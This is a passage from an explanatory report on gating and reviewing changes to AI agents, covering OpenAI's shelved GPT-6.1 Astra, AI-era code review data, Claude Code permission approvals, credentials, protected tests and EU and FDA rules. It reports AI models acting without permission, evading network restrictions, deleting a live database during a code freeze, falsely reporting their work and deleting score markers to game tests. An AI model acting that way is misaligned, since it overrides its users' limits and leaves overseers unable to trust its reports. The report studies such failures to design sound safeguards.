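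One correct warning also doesn't show that the testers' warnings are usually correct. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. In 100 updates they would give 8 correct warnings and 27 false ones, so only 23% of their warnings would be right. Blocking every update that made them uneasy would still make sense if releasing a faulty update did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as delaying a sound one, which might well be the case with 500 million users.

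OpenAI could estimate the real rates by recording the testers' verdicts before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards. This would take a long time, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Most of OpenAI's on-record statements came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. Jain also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free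 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The *Wall Street Journal* did not identify them.

The more alarming details come from the *Journal*'s reporting, as other newspapers relayed it. In some tests the model continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. The newspapers called this deceptive. Rai attributes that description to OpenAI, but Jain's quoted words are milder, and a model can misreport its actions without intending to mislead the user. Another OpenAI model had got around its network restrictions during training on September 20. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

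The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to let bad behaviour block a launch. In 2025, though, the tests looked good and the main warning was the testers' unease, whereas in 2026 at least two evaluations had got worse. It is unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a model because of testers' unease alone.

According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The evaluations could measure both, but people still had to decide how much risk to accept for greater persistence.

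By November 2026 OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that early testers found its code cleaner and that it needed fewer rounds of revision. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it was OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. Because the rating measures capability, it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier model's problems with staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

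Nobody can check whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was right, because the public never used it. Public cases tend to be about changes that someone should have rejected, because a bad release leads to complaints and sometimes a published explanation, while a good model that a company wrongly holds back leaves little trace.

Case reports like these can help people design release gates by showing that a failure is possible and how it came about. Measuring how often it happens would take a record of every release decision over some period, because companies don't publish reports of launches where testers were uneasy and nothing went wrong.

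### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a record that is closer to complete, though it covers changes to ordinary software. The paper studies 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

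Ten months later it had reached the goal. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. This figure covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. AI may not account for all the increase, and He and colleagues' main estimate of its effect on an individual developer is about 1.5 times.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

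| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were probably doing more reviewing in total, even though the share of pull requests they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a commented review would have risen from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment.

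A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully or may have deferred to the AI review. The company did not get faster at careful review. Among pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company kept up by giving commented reviews to a smaller share of its changes.

### What the flat rates leave open

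Despite all this, the usual indicators changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, so shallow review can produce the same figures as careful review. The figures therefore don't show that the lighter review did no harm. In this invented example, the company merges 1,000 pull requests under either kind of review, and 50 of them contain a serious fault when the developer submits them.

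| | Careful review | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults corrected before merging | 40 | 10 |
| Faults merged | 10 | 40 |
| Faults noticed later and reverted | 10 | 10 |
| Faults still in the software | 0 | 30 |

The merge rate is 100% and the revert rate is 1% in both columns. Fewer faults from better AI tools could also explain the equal revert rates, in which case lighter review would be reasonable.

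The company's output grew by about 9% a month, which can also hide faults. If a typical fault took two months to surface, each month's reverts would relate to a smaller, earlier set of changes, and the measured share of changes reverted would be about 16% too low. The error would be smaller if people found most faults within days.

He and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code base within a week of merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. But their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by nearly as much, so they were probably just busier. This measure misses any fault that a different developer fixed. The number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and it is unclear from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new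 ones.

One result suggests that reviewers did not give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected all code, whether or not AI wrote it. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

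To help settle the matter, the company could trace each serious incident to the pull request that caused it and record what kind of review that pull request received. It would also need to account for how reviewers choose where to comment. If they comment mostly on risky changes, those changes may cause more incidents than the ones they approve without comment, even if the comments helped.

A random trial avoids this problem. The company could pick some pull requests at random just before merging, send them to a careful second reviewer, and count the serious faults that the ordinary process had missed. If it repeated this as the review load changed, it could see whether the number was rising. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1% and a rate of 4%, it would need about 420 pull requests each time. A company with hundreds of developers could manage that, though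 it would use up some of the review time it is short of.

Records from public code repositories are even less complete. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments across the whole set. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. A maintainer may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the 61% and 79% figures are upper limits on the share that went unread.

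### Reviewing code at AI laboratories

The companies that build AI agents have the same difficulty with their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements about it from that year. Anthropic predicted that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as fast as its model Claude wrote it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews do much of the checking and people step in only for exceptions.

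These are a company's forecast and remarks by individuals, quoted by researchers who want more auditing. They make it credible that some code at these companies takes effect without anyone reading it, but they don't show how much code does, or whether the automatic reviews catch the important faults.

The companies publish figures on how much work AI does and how often people intervene. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these figures measure whether staff understand the work. On Anthropic's scale, for example, AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it while a person supervises and approves the result, even if that person couldn't explain the result.

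The proposed remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of all such work would fail, 17 audits of randomly chosen work would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

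Such an audit could show whether someone who approved a change without comment had understood it. It would be less useful for deciding whether the change was good, since people can understand a change thoroughly and still misjudge it.

### Approving an agent's actions

People also review agents' work one action at a time. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

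A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Planting dangerous commands is a more informative test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that people stop reading.

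Anthropic was testing the case for its own product, an automated check called auto mode, which replaces most of these requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they might have been more careful on their own machines. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

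Approving a command differs from judging a lasting change to an agent. A permission request interrupts someone who is trying to get other work done, and it concerns a single action, whereas a reviewer at a gate can look at test results and many examples. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Reviewing a plan is more like reviewing a proposed change, so reviewers at a gate may be more attentive than users who approve 97% of permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot mistakes.

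By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added a rule to their settings file that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that, in practice, they allowed almost any command. Adding such a rule is a change to the agent, so a user who is tired of approving single actions can remove the approvals with one edit. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is running, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

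## Keeping a proposed change from activating itself

Reviewers cannot block a proposed change if it can take effect without their approval. A loop that writes to the prompt file the live agent loads can activate its own edits, whatever the reviewers decide.

Suppose a loop proposes adding this sentence to the support agent's prompt: "If the payment record shows a duplicate charge, refund it without asking for a receipt." The table shows one way to move the sentence through its states. Each step belongs to a person or to an account with its own permissions.

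| State of the change | Who makes the transition | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The proposing program, which can write only to its own copy of the files | The exact text, the version it edits and the failures that led to it |
| Tested | A test account, which holds the tests and the reference set | Results for each case, old and new, and the version of the tests |
| Reviewed | A support supervisor | The verdict and the reasons for it |
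| Approved | The manager responsible for refunds | A fingerprint of the exact text, the manager's name, the permitted share of customers and an expiry date |
| Released to a few users | A release program, the only account that can write to the live system | The time, the version and the share of conversations that get it |
| Fully active | The release program, after the manager confirms | Results from the small release and the manager's confirmation |
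| Withdrawn | The release program, or any engineer on duty | The reason, the version restored and the conversations affected |

A rejected or edited proposal goes back to being a draft. In a small team, one person might be both the reviewer and the manager. Separating the proposing program from the release program matters most, because an account that can both propose and release changes can skip every step in between.

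### An instruction and a credential

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts an incident from July 2025. A user had repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to observe a code freeze, which meant changing nothing. On the ninth day of the project, the agent ran a destructive command on the live database and deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. According to the slides, one credential gave the agent access to both the development and live systems, and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

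An instruction is only part of the text a model reads. The model may overlook it in a long conversation, interpret it too narrowly, or follow a conflicting instruction from a web page. With a credential, the database enforces the limit outside the model. It checks the account's permissions and refuses any request they don't allow, regardless of why the model made it.

Even rare failures add up when an agent runs often. An agent that breaks an instruction not to deploy in one of every 10,000 runs will break it about once every ten days if it runs 1,000 times a day.

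Credentials can fail too. An administrator may grant too much access, or the agent may find another account's password in a file. Other technical limits can also fail, as when an OpenAI model got around its network restrictions in September 2026. But a team can test a credential much more directly than an instruction, by logging in as the proposing program and trying to deploy.

### Separate rights to write and merge

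Software teams usually use version control, which stores every version of a file, to separate the right to propose a change from the right to activate it. The proposer writes to a branch, a separate line of edits, and only another account can merge the branch into the version that the live agent loads. The account used by AskALCF's loop can draft a page but not merge it.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), developed at Amazon, builds similar restrictions into the software that runs the agents. It gives each agent a grant that lists what the agent may do. When the agent starts, L3M turns the grant into tokens, and a tool can reach files or the network only if it holds the matching token. An agent can pass part of its grant to agents it starts, but it cannot widen its own grant.

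Several agents in L3M can share a persona, which is a set of prompt files containing instructions, a personality and lasting memories. One agent may study how the others perform and draft a better persona, but no agent can be granted write access to the shared version. A person reads the differences and publishes them.

This protection doesn't extend to an agent's own prompt. Each agent has its own copy of the persona, which it may edit freely. L3M loads that copy the next time the agent starts. The agent may also write new tools for itself, provided they need no more access than it already has. So an agent can change its behaviour without approval, though it can't give itself more access. A bad instruction could still be expensive for a support agent that can already issue refunds.

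Eisenach and colleagues prove many of L3M's rules mathematically, including the rule that no agent can issue a grant to itself. Each proof covers one check, not the whole running system. However, if a person gives an agent an unrestricted command line, the agent can reach its own grant file, and a review prompt is the only barrier. The proofs also don't establish that a permitted change is a good one.

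Restricting an agent can make it less capable. In a test on 37 tasks with three attempts each, L3M solved 41.7% of tasks when its agents had a command line and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. The sample is small, and nobody had tuned L3M for the benchmark. These limits also applied to the agents' ordinary work. Withholding only the right to deploy should reduce capability much less, because a proposer doesn't need that right to write a change.

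### A gate around packages but not instructions

NanoClaw, which runs agents in isolated environments called containers, requires approval for some changes but not others. An agent can install a software package for a single session without asking. To make a package available in every future session, or to connect to a new tool server, it has to send a request. An administrator receives a card with buttons to approve or reject it, and the agent's permanent setup stays the same until someone approves.

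The agent may, however, edit its memory and standing instructions at any time. According to NanoClaw's documentation, these edits leave no approval trail, and the folder that holds them is not under version control. To undo a bad edit, someone has to notice it and then correct the file or restore a backup.

This gate controls lasting additions of software but not lasting changes in behaviour. Suppose a customer persuades the support agent to save the rule "refund first and check later if the customer mentions a supervisor". The rule persists into later sessions, and the agent can follow it with its existing refund tool, without a new package.

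The design is sensible because a personal assistant should be able to remember that its user prefers short answers, and approving every such note would be tiresome. A team could keep this convenience and still have a record if a separate account copied the folder into version control after each session. The agent must not have write access to that history, or it could alter the record too.

### Approval tied to exact content

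Even with separate rights, a change can differ from the approved version by the time it is merged. If the manager approves the duplicate-charge sentence on Monday and the proposer edits its branch on Tuesday, the release program might activate text that nobody approved.

Approvals can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents, to stop a change that was edited after approval from being activated. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The approval records the hash, and the release program calculates it again just before activation and stops if the two differ. L3M does this for build recipes, the files that control how software is assembled. A person runs a command that hashes the recipe, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. L3M stores the result where no agent can write, and any later edit to these files cancels the approval.

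The support agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools, permissions and memory as well as its prompt, so a hash of the prompt alone would still match after someone switched the model. The team should instead hash a list that names the exact version of each part.

Approving something by name gives much weaker protection. NanoClaw's package requests can't specify a version, so the administrator approves a name without knowing exactly which code will arrive. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026), a working draft for workflows that use AI agents, has a similar gap. The workflow compiler warns the user when a workflow adds a new password or a new outside "action" (a reusable piece of code), but not when it uses a new version of an action the team has already approved.

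These warnings also don't block anything, though they can help an attentive reviewer. The compiler writes its output anyway, and once someone commits that output to version control, it becomes the baseline for later comparisons, so a warning that everybody ignored doesn't appear again.

### When an approval should lapse

An approved change can become unsafe even if nobody edits it. UT Austin's slides recommend that, just before acting, the system recheck the facts the approval depended on. For a prompt change, one of those facts is which version of the agent is live.

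Suppose two proposals edit version 41 of the support agent. One tells the agent to rely on the payment record instead of asking for a receipt, and the other tells it to skip the payment record for long-standing customers. Either might be acceptable alone, but together they let long-standing customers get refunds with no evidence. Once the first change is active, the approval of the second should be suspended until someone has tested the combination. The GPT-4o update also combined changes that had looked beneficial separately.

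Approvals should also expire after a set time. UT Austin allows 15 minutes in its example of publishing a quiz for a student. A prompt change with a week-long trial needs a longer limit, or a new approval for each stage.

The slides also give each approval a code that works only once. Suppose the team withdraws the duplicate-charge sentence because it caused wrong refunds. The old approval still matches the text, so without a single-use code, an automatic retry could activate the sentence again.

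### Tests the proposer cannot alter

A proposer that can edit the tests can raise its score more easily by changing them than by improving the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one version deleted the log markers that its score depended on. Eisenach and colleagues describe the same danger in L3M, where a change that breaks a proved property will not compile, but a change that rewrites the property to be weaker will. They therefore recommend keeping the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant.

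For the support agent, the test account would own the test cases, the scoring code, the LLM judge's instructions and the reference set. The proposer could submit a version and receive its results but not read the reference set. It might still learn about the hidden cases by submitting thousands of versions, so the test account should limit submissions and return only overall scores.

When the tests need to change, that change should be a separate proposal, because a reviewer who sees new tests and a new prompt together can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier test.

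### A small first release

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against letting a live agent modify itself in response to feedback, because the feedback is noisy and one bad update could reach every user. It recommends testing changes offline and then releasing them gradually.

Suppose the support agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and pays a wrong refund in 1% of them. The new sentence passes the offline tests but raises the rate to 3%. Releasing it to all conversations at once would cause 40 extra wrong refunds a day, or 280 in a week. Releasing it to only 5% of conversations would cause about 14 in a week.

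A week at 5% also gives the team enough evidence to detect the problem. In that week's 700 conversations, the old prompt would produce about 7 wrong refunds and the new one about 21, a difference very unlikely to be chance. One day is not enough, because the expected numbers are 1 and 3, and the old prompt would produce 3 or more on about 8% of days.

This affects when the release program should withdraw a change automatically. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of three wrong refunds in a day, the program would withdraw many sound changes, but waiting a week to decide would be reckless if the refunds were large. The team could set a weekly limit on the number of wrong refunds and a daily limit on the total amount paid.

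Rollback restores the old prompt but does not recover money already paid. Notes the agent saved in its memory during the trial may also remain, and could keep influencing it under the old prompt. The team should save a copy of the memory before the release and check what has changed. AWS advises testing rollback every quarter, because otherwise a team may not discover that rollback is broken until it needs it.

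A small release is less useful when outcomes take a long time to appear. A week's trial of the research agent would reveal crashes and excessive costs, but not whether its experiments succeed.

### When a stricter policy may activate automatically

Some systems let a program authorise a change only if it makes the agent's policy stricter. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes Antaḥkaraṇa, Deepak Soni's system for running agents that can propose changes to their own policy. A change that tightens the policy may activate automatically once it passes the tests, but a person must always merge one that loosens it. The system itself determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, without relying on the proposer's description.

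The system gives each action a score for novelty and risk. Depending on the score and the type of action, it allows the action, notifies someone or blocks it. In the paper's demonstration, the program used evidence from near misses to propose lowering the cut-off for notification from 0.80 to 0.59. More actions would then trigger a notification, so the change counted as a tightening and activated automatically. The proposer must also predict how each change will affect a set of recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

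This rule limits what a faulty or compromised proposer can do. The proposer can write only policy rules, so it cannot propose edits to the tests or to the code that evaluates its proposals.

But a stricter agent can also be worse. If the scores of 1,000 daily actions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number above the cut-off would rise from 200 to 410. People might then read each notification less carefully, as Anthropic's testers may have done when they refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. In other cases a stricter rule does direct harm, for example by stopping an agent from cancelling a fraudulent payment.

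The paper partly answers this objection by having the system check a tightened policy against recorded cases before the policy takes effect. In an earlier test on three collections of recorded cases, adjusting the thresholds had cut the share of missed problems from 50–67% to zero without causing any false alarms. Live actions may differ from those cases, however, and the paper acknowledges that all its results come from its own tests.

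A series of small tightenings could also make an agent useless, because each one activates automatically while a person has to approve every loosening. The rule can conflict with automatic rollback too. Restoring the cut-off from 0.59 to 0.80 is a loosening, so a person would have to approve it first. One solution is for a person to authorise the return to the old value when the tightening takes effect, with an expiry date on that authorisation.

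The rule is also hard to apply to prompts. A lower cut-off is clearly stricter, but a prompt that calls for one apology isn't obviously stricter than one that calls for three.

### What the 291-state check covers

Antaḥkaraṇa's control program issues a single-use token for each action it allows, and the part of the system that carries out actions rejects any action without one. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* checks this design with a simplified model of how the parts coordinate. A program explored every state the model can reach from its initial state and found 291.

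Three rules held in every state. No action happened without a valid token, no agent acted after a supervisor had stopped it, and no token worked twice. The checker must also catch deliberately broken models, to show that it doesn't pass everything. It took four steps to find the bypass in a model that allowed action without a token, and eight and five steps to catch the other two broken models.

This is strong evidence about the model, but the model leaves out the learned component that scores each action. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the control program will allow it and issue a valid token, and the action will happen even though all three rules hold. The check also covers only a small version of the coordination logic. To keep the model in line with the real code, the project runs a million artificial action records through it, which can reveal mismatches but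 can't prove there are none.

### The dispute over approving everything

The simplest rule for an improvement loop is that a person signs off every change. AWS calls this a mistake, because it creates a bottleneck that slows the team down and encourages people to bypass the process. It recommends three tiers of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor changes to prompt wording, logging settings | Automated tests |
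| Medium | New tool connections, changes to a prompt's structure, model settings | Automated tests and review by a colleague |
| High | More autonomy, new kinds of tool, a different model, changes to safeguards | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

AWS's warning about bypassing is plausible, though AWS offers no data for it. Many Claude Code users added rules that let commands run without asking, and the company that doubled its output ended up with humans reviewing a smaller share of its changes. If every change requires sign-off, people will probably approve some carelessly, and the important changes may then get no more attention than the trivial ones.

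Sorting changes into tiers is difficult because a small edit can have a large effect. The line Anthropic added to Claude Code to shorten its replies might have passed as a minor wording change, and it had caused no regressions in weeks of testing. AWS reserves the low tier for edits that cannot materially alter behaviour, but a team often doesn't know in advance which edits those are.

Small changes also add up. Suppose the support agent wrongly pays 4% of refund requests, and each of twelve wording changes adds half a percentage point. With 400 fresh test cases per version, the measured difference between one version and the next has a standard error of 1.4 to 2.1 points, so the tests will rarely detect any single change. After twelve changes the error rate is 10%. That is 6 points above the original, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.8, so a test comparing those two versions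 will very likely detect the increase.

A loop may also learn to exploit the low tier. If small edits activate automatically and large ones wait for a week, a proposer rewarded for accepted changes will tend to split large edits into small ones. This is a version of the score drift that Moser and colleagues describe, and the remedy is similar. Each automatic change since the last version a person approved should count towards a limit. When the total reaches the limit, or after a month, a person should review all the changes together, and the team should re-test the agent against the last approved version.

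Sorting changes by what they could affect is also safer than sorting them by how they look. UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences and reversibility, and require two people or an emergency procedure for destructive ones. L3M calculates how much review a tool needs from what the tool can reach, so a tool cannot declare itself harmless. On the same principle, a one-sentence edit to the refund rules should go to a person, but an equally short edit to the greeting need not.

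The guidance also conflicts on what to do when an approver doesn't respond. AWS would let a low-risk change proceed automatically after a time limit, while UT Austin would never treat an absent operator as permission. A change that is safe enough to activate without review should be in the automatic tier from the start. Any other change still needs a person's judgement after the time limit, so the request should go to someone else.

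### Classes of change authorised in advance

Medical device regulators have a similar problem, because requiring a full review of every software update would delay useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

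A company could write a similar plan for its support agent. The plan might let the loop change the agent's tone if the new prompt passes 400 tests, but require a person to approve any change to tools, refund rules or the tests. People would still decide which changes are acceptable, but only once for each class of change.

The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank, and members including Apple and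 Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. According to a note on the page, its text doesn't yet include amendments made in 2026, so a provider should check the amended version before relying on the exemption.

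The approaches differ in who authorises the plan. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, but for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems under Article 43. CERRE notes that providers can also choose how broadly to define that first assessment. A broad definition means fewer new assessments later, which gives a provider a reason to plan for more kinds of change than it has examined.

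CERRE lists system prompt revisions that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance with these rules, along with new tools and changes to human oversight. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement calls for people to supervise a high-risk system while it is in use, but does not require a person to approve every change. The 2026 amendments allow the European Commission to limit this and other requirements for AI in certain regulated products, where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

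People who authorise changes in advance can miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a pre-declared plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores with a different meaning and may give worse warnings, although nobody has changed it. Changing a support agent whose messages feed a fraud-detection system could cause the same problem, so a plan should name the systems that depend on the agent and include them in the tests.

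Most of these EU duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A customer-support agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A loop that keeps rewriting an older recruitment agent could therefore bring it under the Act, which is another reason to measure the accumulated change as well as each edit.
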